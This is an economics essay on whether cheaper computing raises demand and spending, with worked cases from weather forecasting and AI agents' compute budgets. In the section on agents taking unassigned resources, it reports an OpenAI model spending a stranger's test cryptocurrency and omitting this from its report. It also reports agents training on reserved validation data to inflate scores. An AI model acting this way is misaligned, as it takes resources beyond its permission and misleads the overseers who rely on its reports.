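Digital sound is one of the uses of computing that have plainly reached a limit. A recording must sample a sound wave more than twice per cycle to capture it, and people hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles a second, so about 40,000 samples a second are enough. Compact discs, which went on sale in 1982, used 44,100 for each of two channels. Computing has become vastly cheaper since, but music services still commonly use that rate because a listener would not hear the difference at a higher one.

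Screens have a similar limit. A person with normal sight can separate details about a sixtieth of a degree apart. On a phone held 30 centimetres away, that works out to about 290 dots per inch, a density phones passed around 2010. Even a headset that filled the whole field of view, roughly 200 degrees by 130, would need at most about 94 million dots to match that detail everywhere, or 11 times as many as a 4K television.

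The limit can also come from the task, as with payroll, where the amount of work depends on how many people have jobs.

These limits apply to the result, but not always to the computing behind it. Playing a film takes a fixed amount of calculation for each frame, but an animation studio can use hours of processor time to create that frame, with more realistic hair, water and shadows each time computers improve. Machines can also process more text than a person could read. Someone who read 240 words a minute for all 16 waking hours would get through about 300,000 tokens a day. Four average requests from agents on OpenRouter in October 2026 contained more text than that, nearly all of it input that no person needs to read. The senses therefore firmly limit the computing used for playback and display, but have much less effect on uses where a machine works through many possibilities to produce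 one answer.

### Does being a general input make a difference?

People who think demand for computing has no limit can reply that cloth and cars are consumer goods, while computing is an input to almost everything, so when one use is exhausted there are always others.

Steel is a good test of this reply, because builders, railways, shipyards and carmakers all use it. Between 1860 and 2011, American steelworkers' output per hour rose more than 100-fold, and the price of steel fell by a similar proportion. Demand had at first risen sharply when the price fell, but it later almost completely stopped responding. This happened even though steel has thousands of uses, partly because aluminium and plastics replaced it in some products.

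Bessen's model suggests that demand for a good levels off later if its uses have a wider range of values, with many worth paying for only at very low prices. Having more uses doesn't delay this by itself. If a good has a thousand times as many uses at every value, people buy a thousand times as much of it at every price, and the elasticity stays the same. A general input therefore has a bigger market than a narrow one, but demand for both levels off at the same price if their uses have the same range of values.

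Demand for computing does seem to have kept growing over an unusually wide range of prices. The prices of cotton cloth and British light each fell by a factor in the thousands or less before demand weakened. The price of computing power fell about 70 billion-fold between 1945 and 2000, and for much of that time spending on it was still growing faster than the economy. This is evidence that computing differs from cloth and lighting in degree, but weaker evidence that it differs in kind, because computers' share of national income later stopped rising.

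Energy is an even more general input than steel, and probably as general as computing. Energy use per person in the United States peaked in the 1970s and has since fallen by about a fifth. In Britain it has fallen by more than a third since 2000. Electricity use per person has been roughly flat in the United States since about 2000, at 12,000 to 13,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and has dropped by more than a quarter in Britain since 2005. Incomes rose in both countries over these periods. Worldwide, energy use is still growing, mostly because people in poorer countries are using more.

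Part of the decline in rich countries' energy use is misleading, because they import more of their steel and manufactured goods than they used to, and other countries burn the fuel. Better engines, boilers and lamps also provide more motion, heat and light from each unit of energy, so people may be getting more of all three while buying less energy. The biggest difference from computing is that energy has never had a comparable long fall in price, and oil became several times more expensive in the 1970s. Flat energy use therefore shows that an economy can grow without using more of a general input, but it doesn't show that people would use no more energy if it became a thousand times cheaper.

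The plateau in American electricity use may also be about to end. Data centres used about 560 kilowatt-hours per American in 2024. If Berkeley Lab's projection is right, they will use about 1,850 in 2030, an increase equal to roughly a tenth of what the average American uses now. Demand for electricity was flat for two decades while people used it for much the same things. It is rising again mainly because of data centres, which hardly existed as a use of electricity when the plateau began.

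## Weather forecasting: one lasting goal and its use of computing

Weather forecasters have had much the same goal since the 1950s and have kept using more computing to achieve it, whereas data centres were a new use for electricity.

Thirty-five countries support the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which predicts the weather 3 to 15 days ahead. In 1975 ECMWF rented time on a computer that would have needed 12 days to produce a ten-day forecast. The Cray-1 supercomputer cut the time to five hours, and ECMWF issued its first regular forecast in 1979. According to ECMWF's *The critical role of high-performance computing in medium-range weather forecasting*, the system it has used since 2022 runs 28 million times as fast as the Cray it installed in 1978.

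### How a forecast uses computation

To make a numerical forecast, a computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and starts with an estimate of the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each one. It uses the laws of physics to calculate how the boxes will affect one another over the next few minutes, updates them all, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast.

Forecasters can use extra computing in several ways. They can divide the atmosphere into smaller boxes to capture smaller features, such as valleys and individual storms. They can run an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, to estimate how likely each outcome is. They can also include more physics in the model, such as ocean currents and sea ice, and use more observations to estimate the starting conditions.

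Forecasts with smaller boxes need much more computation. Halving the distance between grid points in all three dimensions produces eight times as many boxes. The time between updates must also halve, because the calculation breaks down if a disturbance can cross a box before the next update. The forecast then takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as much computation. Forecasters often keep the same vertical layers, however. ECMWF reports that refining its ensemble's grid from 18 to 9 kilometres took eight times as much computation, which is what halving the two horizontal distances and the time step would give.

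Adding runs takes less computing, but it also brings diminishing returns. Suppose the true chance of a storm is 10 per cent and an ensemble estimates it by counting how many runs produce one. With 51 independent runs, the estimate will typically be off by about 4 percentage points. Reducing that to 0.4 points takes 5,100 runs, because this kind of error falls with the square root of the number of runs. Extra runs also don't correct faults that all the runs share.

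### Steady gains from exponential growth

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured what extra computing achieved in five fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they compared computing power over the years with a measure of performance, such as the playing strength of chess programs or the success rate of oil drilling. For weather, they used temperature forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

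Computing power accounted for 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement, depending on the field. Steady gains required exponential growth in computing power, so increasing it from a million units to ten million produced about as much improvement as increasing it from ten units to 100. In weather forecasting, each tenfold increase reduced the error in three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit, or 0.2°C.

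These percentages may overstate computing's contribution. Satellites and forecasting methods improved over the same decades that computers got faster, and a comparison over time cannot fully separate their effects.

Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, acknowledge the same problem with climate models, which use similar physics to simulate decades instead of days. They scored 159 models from five generations against the observed climate. Error fell by 13.5 per cent for each doubling of estimated computing, but they attribute this to computing and scientific progress together. At that rate, halving the error of the latest generation would take 28 times as much computing. Between the first generation and the latest, the error in sea-level pressure fell by a factor of 3.5, while the error in rainfall fell by only 7 per cent.

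### What a fixed goal implies

Results like these make it possible to work out how an agent with one fixed goal would respond to cheaper computing. Suppose that forecast errors cost the agent something, and that this loss shrinks as the amount of computing, *C*, grows. Computing costs *p* per unit. The agent wants to minimise:

total cost = *k* × *C*^(−*a*) + *p* × *C*

Here *k* is the loss from errors when *C* is 1, and *a* describes how quickly extra computing reduces that loss. The agent should add computing until the next unit costs as much as it saves:

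*a* × *k* × *C*^(−*a* − 1) = *p*

Solving for *C* gives:

*C* = (*a* × *k* ÷ *p*)^(1 ÷ (1 + *a*))

The price elasticity is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + *a*), which is below one for any positive *a*. In the storm estimate, error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so if the loss is proportional to the error, *a* is 0.5 and the elasticity is two thirds. A tenfold fall in price then raises use 4.6-fold and cuts spending to 46% of its old level.

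The result changes if every tenfold increase in computing is worth the same to the agent. The benefit then grows with the logarithm of *C*, and the benefit of the next unit is *v* ÷ *C*, where *v* is a constant. The agent buys until *v* ÷ *C* equals *p*, so its spending, *p* × *C*, always equals *v*, and the elasticity is exactly one.

The agent may also have a threshold goal, such as a forecast accurate enough to decide whether to close a port. Once it can afford the computing needed to reach the threshold, it buys only that amount.

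| How computing serves the goal | Elasticity | Use after a tenfold price fall | Spending after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls with the square root of *C* (*a* = 0.5) | 0.67 | 4.6 times as much | 0.46 of its old level |
| Loss falls 13.5% per doubling, as in climate models (*a* = 0.21) | 0.83 | 6.7 times as much | 0.67 |
| Loss falls as slowly as NOAA's temperature errors (*a* = 0.03) | 0.97 | 9.4 times as much | 0.94 |
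| Benefit grows with the logarithm of *C* | 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| Threshold already reached | 0 | unchanged | 0.1 |

The value of 0.03 is the middle of the 0.02 to 0.04 range that Thompson and colleagues found for weather. When *a* is this small, the loss falls almost linearly with the logarithm of *C*, so the elasticity is nearly one.

Spending falls least where computing helps least, because the agent's losses hardly shrink there. The equation for the agent's best choice also means that it should spend *a* times its remaining loss on computing. If errors still cost it €1 billion a year, it should spend €500 million a year at an *a* of 0.5, but only €30 million at 0.03. An agent with good returns spends heavily at first and then cuts back as its errors shrink, while one with poor returns never spends much but has little reason to cut back.

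Claim A, that use rises as cost falls, therefore holds for a fixed goal unless the goal is a threshold that the agent has already reached. Claim B, that spending rises too, is false in every row of the table. If computing became a billion times cheaper, an agent with an *a* of 0.5 would use a million times as much computing but spend a thousandth as much on it.

The formula assumes that the benefit has a ceiling, because the best possible outcome is zero error. Small errors in the starting conditions grow until they make the forecast useless, so no amount of computing could predict a particular day's weather months ahead. Any unavoidable loss adds a constant to the total cost and leaves the elasticity unchanged. The logarithmic rule, by contrast, cannot hold indefinitely, because error cannot fall below zero. As forecasts approach their limit, the elasticity must drop below one.

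For a goal with no upper limit, such as calculating digits of pi, the elasticity can be above one. If the benefit grows as *C*^*b*, with *b* between 0 and 1, the same method gives an elasticity of 1 ÷ (1 − *b*). Demand can also be elastic when a fixed goal first comes within reach. A ten-day forecast that takes 12 days to compute is worthless, so ECMWF had no use for a slow computer in daily forecasting. Its demand for computing for that purpose rose from zero once it could afford a fast enough computer.

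People can end up spending less on computing after they reach a threshold, as happened in chess. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of chess systems fell after peaking in 1996 and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played its two matches against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs kept getting stronger, but after Deep Blue won the second match there was much less reason to pay for a special supercomputer.

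### Does ECMWF behave like this?

ECMWF's use of computing clearly satisfies claim A. Its spending is harder to trace, but its electricity use gives some idea of how its use of other resources changed. ECMWF reports that the Cray-1 needed 288 kilowatts. The present system uses about 40 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of nearly 4,600 kilowatts, which is about 16 times as much as the Cray-1. The energy needed for each calculation fell about 1.8 million-fold, but the number of calculations grew by an even larger factor.

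That looks more like claim B than the formula allows. This may be because accurate forecasts are worth more than they used to be, which would raise *k*. If electricity were the only cost and *a* were 0.5, the value of avoiding errors would have had to rise about 85,000-fold to explain the growth in electricity use, which is absurd. If *a* were 0.03, it would have had to rise only about 27-fold, but even that is probably too much for economic growth alone to explain.

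ECMWF now also provides climate and air-quality services for the European Union, and sets aside a quarter of its computing capacity for its member countries to run their own regional models and research. Because of these additional purposes, even a weather centre is not a perfect example of a buyer with a fixed goal. At least some of the growth in its electricity use comes from serving many separate uses, as it does elsewhere in computing.

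Public budgets make the record harder to interpret. Hawkins and Weger report in *HPC2020* that ECMWF upgrades its supercomputer every four or five years on average. Muir (2020) reports that it agreed to pay €80 million over four years for the present system, which was to be five times as fast as the previous one. If an organisation spends the same amount on each new machine, its demand for computing will have an elasticity of one whatever its goal. Steady spending would therefore be weak evidence that the benefit of computing grows with the logarithm of the amount used.

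Price limits what forecasters can do. ECMWF's *A major programme to ensure NWP exploits the potential* warned that running more complex future forecasting systems on existing types of computer would raise the centre's energy use to an unviable level. Refining the grid spacing from 9 kilometres to 1 would take about 730 times as much computing, even with the same number of vertical layers. Forecasters already know how they would use that much computing to pursue the same goal, so this is a latent use.

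### Forecasts without the physics

Since about 2022, researchers have found a way to make forecasts with much less computing. They train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on a detailed reconstruction of past weather. The network learns how the atmosphere usually changes over a short period, often six hours, and makes a longer forecast by repeatedly using its own output as the next starting point. Colfescu and colleagues compared five-day forecasts and found that four of these networks matched or beat ECMWF's main physics model at predicting the large-scale pattern of pressure.

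Once trained, a learned weather model needs very little computing. NOAA introduced several in December 2025. One produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3 per cent of the computing that NOAA's main physics model needs, according to TechSpot. NOAA's learned ensemble uses 9 per cent of the computing that its physics ensemble needs and gives useful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead (Unofficial Networks, 2025). The saving is smaller for the ensemble partly because NOAA already ran its physics ensemble on a coarser grid than its main physics model.

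ECMWF's learned ensemble became operational on 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) says it is more than ten times faster than the physics model and uses about a thousandth of the energy. It also beats the best physics models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent for some, including surface temperature.

Some of this saving comes from making a less detailed forecast. ECMWF's learned ensemble has a 31-kilometre grid, while its physics ensemble has a 9-kilometre grid. Moving a physics model to the coarser grid, with a longer time step to match, would by itself cut its computing about 41-fold. The remaining factor of about 24 would come from learning. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) makes a similar point about NeuralGCM, which combines physics with learning. NeuralGCM needs 1,000 to 100,000 times less computing than the models its developers compared it with, but its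 grid is also 8 to 40 times coarser.

The full saving in computing is real for forecasts of large-scale weather, because the learned models are accurate on a coarser grid, where a physics model would lose accuracy. The comparison overstates the saving for local forecasts, because the learned ensemble provides less local detail. Physics models also still do better on extreme weather, according to Carbon Brief, and warning people about extreme weather is one of the main reasons to have forecasts.

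### What training costs

The savings figures from NOAA and ECMWF leave out training. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) compares several models in V100-days, or days of work by one V100, an older Nvidia graphics chip. *AIFS* (2024) describes training an early version of ECMWF's learned model on 64 newer chips for about a week, equivalent to roughly 900 V100-days.

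| Model | Training, in V100-days |
|---|---|
| ASTRA | 94 |
| ECMWF's AIFS, 2024 version | about 900 |
| GenCast | 960 |
| GraphCast | 2,688 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 14,293 |

*Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* shows that the most heavily trained of these took about 150 times as much training as the least. Once trained, ASTRA produces one ensemble member in 41 seconds on a gaming graphics card.

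Training these models takes far more energy than running them, but not much by the standards of a weather centre. Colfescu and colleagues estimate that training took about 2,900 kilowatt-hours for GraphCast and 62,000 for another model, Pangu-Weather. ECMWF's supercomputer uses the first amount in about 40 minutes and the second in about 14 hours. A five-day GraphCast forecast takes about 0.001 kilowatt-hours, so if the model makes four forecasts a day for a year, training accounts for more than 99 per cent of the energy.

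In *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*, Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026) found that the energy learned models save in forecasting quickly makes up for the energy used to train them. Over a year, including training, learned models used 21 to 1,273 times less energy than a physics model. The range is wide because researchers have to estimate these figures from running times and hardware specifications. Colfescu and colleagues found no published measurements of the energy used per forecast for any of the models they assessed. The estimates also leave out the energy used for failed experiments and for reconstructing past weather, which requires a physics model.

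When training costs less, people may do more of it. *Otter Weather* (2026) presents a family of models that need less training, partly so that universities, start-ups and poorer countries' weather agencies can train their own. ECMWF says more than 60 models for forecasts several weeks ahead are in development for a competition. Many teams are solving the same problem separately, so some of this computing is due to the number of teams and not only to how much the goal requires.

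### What the centres did with the savings

Learned models are a software advance, so they are a stricter test of demand than cheaper chips. Suppose new software lets each run use a thousandth as much computing. With an *a* of 0.5, a fixed-goal agent would make 100 times as many runs and use a tenth as much computing in total. Under the logarithmic rule, it would make 1,000 times as many runs and use the same amount of computing as before, so it would not need a bigger computer in either case.

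An earlier saving at ECMWF fits the logarithmic rule. In 2021 it began running its physics model with less precise arithmetic, which hardly affected the forecasts. Welum's *ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System* reproduces the centre's statement that it used the freed computing for finer vertical layers in its ensemble. But ECMWF already had the computer, so using the spare capacity cost it little. The decision shows that forecasters could improve their forecasts with more computing, but not how much they would have paid to do so.

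ECMWF has not yet used learned models to make a much larger operational ensemble. Its learned ensemble has 51 members, the same number as its physics ensemble, even though each run uses far less energy. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* mentions the prospect of larger and more frequent ensembles. *Diffusion-LAM* (2025), which presents a learned model for regional forecasts, notes more generally that a centre can use the savings for more runs instead of reducing its energy use. Computing is not the only constraint, because someone also has to store, send out and interpret the forecasts, and ECMWF's learned models already produce about 6 terabytes of them a day.

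Neither centre has replaced its physics models, and so far learned forecasts have mostly added to the computing the centres do. ECMWF runs its learned and physics ensembles side by side, and still needs physics to estimate the starting conditions for both. NOAA's administrator presented its learned models as a way to provide forecasts "at a lower cost" (NOAA), but NOAA introduced a hybrid ensemble that combines learned and physics forecasts, so the physics ensemble has to keep running.

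ECMWF is also buying more hardware. It specified two graphics chips for its present system in 2019 and now has 248, including 120 added in 2025. ECMWF's *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility (HPCF)* invites bids for a new supercomputer to run physics and learned models, with separate resources for training. In *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* (Modigliani, Palkovič and colleagues, 2026), the centre's director of computing says that forecasting and AI require "sustained investment on an unprecedented scale".

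This is more than the formula predicts for a software advance, but it doesn't refute the formula. Learned models have not yet taken over the work that uses the most computing, and training them is a new task. Chips have also become cheaper, which would increase a fixed-goal agent's use of computing even without new software. Rivalry seems to matter too, since ECMWF's *Computing power is the backbone for sustaining world-leading weather forecasts* warns that Europe will fall behind without more investment. But ECMWF is seeking money for its next computer, so its appeals are weaker evidence of demand than what its member countries agree to pay.

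The price of the new supercomputer will therefore be evidence about claim B. The machine is due to be installed in 2027, and ECMWF wants it to run for five years. At the €20 million a year ECMWF agreed to pay for the present system, five years would cost €100 million before inflation. A price close to that would fit an elasticity of about one. A much higher price would support claim B, unless most of the extra money is for services other than weather forecasting.

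## AI agents: what current systems do with more computing

Governments decide how much computing a weather centre buys, but an AI agent partly controls how much it uses. Within limits that people set, it decides how long to reason, what to try next and when to stop. If current systems themselves want more computing, those decisions should show it.

### How extra computing improves an answer

The simplest way to use more computing is to reason for longer. A language model that writes out intermediate steps can correct a mistake before it answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a way to control how long a model reasons, called budget forcing. A reasoning model normally writes a marker when it has finished thinking. Researchers can suppress the marker and add the word "Wait", which makes the model continue when it would otherwise have stopped. Doing this improved the results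 of a model named s1-32B on reasoning tests.

Agents can also use more computing to make many attempts and select the best. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success and a reliable test can pick out a correct answer, five attempts succeed 67 per cent of the time, ten 89 per cent and twenty 99 per cent. Without a reliable test, more attempts can do harm. If a developer takes the most common answer, and the model gives the right answer in 20 per cent of attempts but the same wrong one in 30 per cent, extra attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

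Lowering the price of an attempt does not lead to many more attempts on a problem like this. Suppose a correct answer is worth $10 and a developer runs all the attempts at once. At 10 cents each, the fourteenth attempt is the last one worth paying for. At 1 cent each, it is the twenty-fourth. A tenfold price cut therefore raises the number of attempts 1.7-fold, and spending falls from $1.40 to 24 cents.

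Agents can make use of much more computing on hard problems. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-two chance of success on half the problems in a set and a one-in-a-thousand chance on the other half. With ten attempts at each problem, an agent would solve about 50 per cent of the set, and with a thousand it would solve about 82 per cent.

Developers can also put agents into teams, where some plan the work and others carry it out or check it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. It points out that more machines can't substitute for more time, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while extra machines only allow more experiments in each round.

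In Jaffe and Sherburn's main set-up, one agent chose the experiments, another wrote and ran the code, and other models monitored them for rule-breaking. The researchers also gave the whole job to a single agent. The team cost $190 a run in model fees and the single agent $101, but their results were statistically indistinguishable. This was not a fair test of teams in general, because the work was divided to separate research judgement from coding skill, and part of the extra cost was for the monitors.

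### Where the curves flatten or turn down

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues with this formula:

accuracy ≈ *a* × log(tokens) + *b*

Each doubling of tokens adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. This can't continue for ever, since accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. According to the guide, returns drop sharply beyond a budget that depends on the task.

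*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) shows the same pattern for open models. Accuracy rises steadily with each multiplication of computing, then levels off. On two easier mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH500, it levelled off at less than 10^16 calculations per question. On AIME25, which uses competition mathematics, and GPQA, which uses PhD-level science, it kept rising up to much larger amounts of computing. Where accuracy levels off depends on how hard the task is for the model, so a plateau on school arithmetic is a poor guide to the demand for computing in research mathematics.

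For some tasks, extra computing can make answers worse. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines models that take in images as well as text. Cutting their reasoning off at 300 tokens lowered their scores, so longer reasoning helped overall. But on tasks that needed no reasoning, such as recognising what is in a picture, extra computing generally brought no improvement and sometimes led the models to describe things that were not there. The paper suggests training a simple classifier to decide which questions should get extra computing.

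According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, models trained to write long chains of reasoning keep going even when the answer is obvious, and the extra steps can introduce errors. Researchers call this overthinking. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) therefore proposes measuring what each additional part of the reasoning contributes, not just final accuracy. Generating 8,000 tokens costs 16 times as much as generating 500, so a model that stopped at the right moment could be cheaper and more accurate. When extra reasoning lowers accuracy, a buyer who wanted only the right answer would refuse more computing even if it were free.

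The same kind of model can overthink an easy question and, as budget forcing shows, stop too soon on a hard one. A habit learned in training explains both mistakes better than a desire for computing does. An agent that valued computing for its own sake would have no reason to stop early, and one that weighed the benefit of each token would not continue after the answer was obvious.

### The argument that reasoning models have no saturation point

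*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, published in November 2025 by Philipp Wiesner and three colleagues, argues that reasoning models have removed the limits that used to contain demand for computing. Its argument has roughly four steps:

1. Earlier waves of computing, such as search, social media and video streaming, slowed down when their markets matured or people had no more attention to give.
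2. Early language models had a different limit. They learned from human writing, and once they had absorbed most of the good text, more computing brought diminishing returns.
3. Reasoning models can generate their own training material, attempt problems and learn from the results. When they answer a question, more computing also lets them reason for longer and search more widely.
4. Since more computing keeps improving the results, developers will immediately reinvest any gain in efficiency. Even if hardware became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times, deeper reasoning and wider use would probably absorb the gains.

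The paper says that demand has no natural limit "as long as compute yields better performance", and its argument depends on that condition. On many individual tasks, more computing eventually stops improving performance. According to the paper, accuracy improves steadily with computing when a model searches through branching lines of reasoning, but the studies of overthinking show that this is not always true of reasoning models in general.

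Wiesner and colleagues could reply that people will move on to harder tasks when a model has mastered the easy ones. This is plausible, especially in mathematics, where open problems are plentiful and a computer can check a proof. It strengthens the argument as a forecast of electricity use, the paper's subject. But the demand then depends on people, at present mostly customers and developers, continually supplying harder problems, so a model with one finite task would not have the same demand.

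The paper also says that self-training can continue only while there are "reward signals", meaning some way to tell good results from bad. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn took four of their research tasks and hid the scoring method and the data that agents normally used to check their progress. The agents then got roughly half as much out of their computing, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. If the effect is real, extra computing helps less on problems where nobody can define success clearly, including many that people care about.

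Full reinvestment would also be less dramatic than "no saturation" suggests. If each doubling of computing brings the same benefit, a buyer with a fixed purpose spends the same amount whatever the price, as in the weather example. Efficiency would then save no money, which supports the paper's warning, but it would not by itself increase spending. For spending to grow, developers would need new customers, new tasks or results valuable enough to justify a bigger budget.

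Newer models do not always use their efficiency gains to do more computing on the same task. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task in a simulation. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI could presumably have let Astra work for the full 75 minutes, and it might have scored higher, but customers also value speed. Time is only a rough measure of computing, because a model may finish sooner by using more or faster chips.

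### How agents use a budget

*TasteVal* provides the most detailed evidence on how agents use limited computing. It contains eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data and improving a model's behaviour. An agent has 40 hours of work on one H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and must finish within 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same budgets and compared the agents with the best expert on each task.

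Researchers measured how much chip time AI models and human experts needed to reach the same score. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of chip time to match a result that took an expert 40. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

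Better agents can therefore need less computing or make good use of more, depending on the goal. Opus 5.5 can stop less than halfway through its budget if the goal is to match the expert, but it has another 23 hours to improve if the goal is the best possible score. Newer models are better at using those last hours. After the first 30 hours, 21 per cent of runs by OpenAI's GPT-5 improved their chosen result on the final test, compared with 43 per cent of runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This is some of the best support for the no-saturation argument, because it suggests that more capable agents plateau later.

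The agents made these gains by refining known ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the agents' submitted results, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. They warn that progress could slow if further gains require original ideas.

The rules required the agents to use their entire budget of chip time, and the software prevented them from finishing early. The fact that they used it all is therefore not evidence that they wanted it.

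The agents' use of tokens is more revealing, because tokens did not count against the chip budget. While an experiment was running, an agent could think about the next one, read research papers or idle until the results arrived. More thinking during the wait would not have delayed anything, and the agents had instructions to use that time for research and planning. Even so, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote a special version of the software to make Claude Opus 5.0 think more, which prevented the model from idling before it had generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished.

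With extra thinking, Opus 5.0 was about 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, but the plausible range was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have achieved nothing. It also raised the total cost of a run by 53 per cent. In some runs, the model predicted results and set conditions for abandoning an experiment, and it searched the literature much more widely. If the extra thinking did help, the model had previously left useful computing unused, even though the rules let it use that computing without penalty.

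The people paying for those tokens might have preferred the idling. If costs build up evenly over a run, the extra thinking let the model reach its old score with 28 per cent less chip time, but at about 11 per cent higher total cost. An agent that wanted computing, or just the highest score, should have used the free tokens, though one trained to save its customers money had some reason not to.

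Thinking can also replace experiments, since an agent that can predict a result does not need to use chip time to find it out. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the history of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between simply repeating the last score and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. As predictions improve, an agent may use more computing for reasoning and less for experiments, so counting only one of them would misrepresent its demand.

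The agents also checked their work less than people did. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts repeated the same experiment to measure how much its score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. By contrast, the paperclip maker that Bostrom imagines keeps spending resources to make sure it has succeeded. A more capable agent might check more, but current ones neglect checking even when they have chip time for it.

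Epoch AI has also tested AI models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) described an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to set a token budget for other models. It set the budget so low that 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer, then treated those failures as a discovery about the models' abilities. An agent that overvalued computing would have been more likely to set the budget too high. The simplest explanation is that GPT-6 Astra misjudged how much computing the job needed.

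None of these experiments measures how an agent responds to price. *TasteVal* gave agents a fixed amount of chip time that they could not save or exchange. Researchers could test price response by giving an agent money to divide between computing and other ways of pursuing its goal, such as buying data or expert advice. They could then vary the price of computing and calculate the agent's elasticity of demand for it, as economists do for human buyers.

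### Agents that take what nobody assigned them

Agents sometimes take resources without permission. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, reported that an OpenAI model without funds for a coding task spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. The model took cryptocurrency, not computing, and according to the article's headline, it did so to finish the task.

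People can also use AI agents to take computing for their own purposes. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, described an AI agent that takes over other people's AI models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Attackers built it for that purpose, so it is evidence of what criminals want from cheap computing.

The wallet case is relevant to the argument about machines even though the agent took money rather than computing. An agent that takes money in order to finish a coding task is treating resources as an instrumental goal, as Bostrom predicted, and a similar agent might take chip time if its task required it. But the agent needed the money for the task, and the case is no evidence that it would have kept collecting money once it had enough to finish.

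An agent trying to get a high score will seek more computing only when that is the easiest way to get one, and cheating is often easier. A third of the results that Jaffe and Sherburn threw out in *TasteVal* involved training on the data reserved for checking progress, the most common violation. Such training can raise the score an agent sees without improving its work, and it requires no extra chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of four leading models, which they attribute partly to how they wrote the instructions and designed the tasks.

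A researcher could test whether an agent wants computing for itself or only to raise its score by offering it extra computing that cannot improve the score, perhaps after it has already reached the maximum. An agent that wants only the score should decline or ignore the offer. If the agent accepted, the researcher would still have to rule out that it accepts offers out of habit or believes the computing might be useful later.

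### People set the training, the budgets and the products

The main difficulty with all this evidence is that people shaped the behaviour it describes. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* says that companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek have rewarded models during training for deliberating longer, checking steps and correcting errors. A model may therefore write thousands of tokens about a simple question because its developer was trying to improve its answers to hard ones.

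Training can also produce restraint. A developer that has to pay for chips, or whose customers complain about slow replies, has reason to train a model to stop. The idle agents in *TasteVal* may have learned this, or they may have slept because the software gave them a convenient tool for it. Jaffe and Sherburn's results don't show whether either explanation is right or the agents just lacked interest in more computing.

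Customers make many of the remaining decisions. They choose a model's reasoning effort, and their budgets determine how long an agent can work. An average *TasteVal* run cost $282 for Opus 5.5, including the chip, and $9,123 for a human expert, including salary. Jaffe and Sherburn think agents could do significantly better if people spent as much on them as on the experts. The agents had about a thirtieth as much money because of how the researchers designed the experiment.

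The agents' behaviour thus partly reflects human demand, as does the growth in token sales from the same products. Current agents do useful research and leave free tokens unused, which counts against the idea that any agent capable of useful research will automatically use all the computing it can get. This behaviour is much weaker evidence about future agents with different training, or about agents that control their own budgets.

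To separate the effects of training from those of the task, researchers could train several copies of a model that differ only in how heavily training penalises each token, then give every copy the same task and unlimited free computing. If the copies trained with heavy penalties still stopped early, the cause would be their training. If all the copies used similar amounts of computing, the task would be the more likely explanation for how much they used.

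## Where new uses come from: human wants and the firms that serve them

People decided what earlier computers were for, and they set the tasks and budgets of today's AI agents. Computing has therefore grown only as fast as people found new uses for it. A simple model shows how many new uses they must find for spending to keep rising.

### What an elasticity above one requires

A latent use, one not yet worth its price, becomes worthwhile when the price of computation falls below the use's value per unit of computation. That value can be tiny even if people care about the result. Suppose a payslip and an hour of online video are each worth 10p, but the payslip takes a thousand operations and the video takes ten trillion. Video then becomes worthwhile only when computation costs one ten-billionth of what it did when payroll became worthwhile.

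Suppose that all the uses worth more than a price *p* per unit together want this much computation:

*Q* = *K* × *p*^(−*b*)

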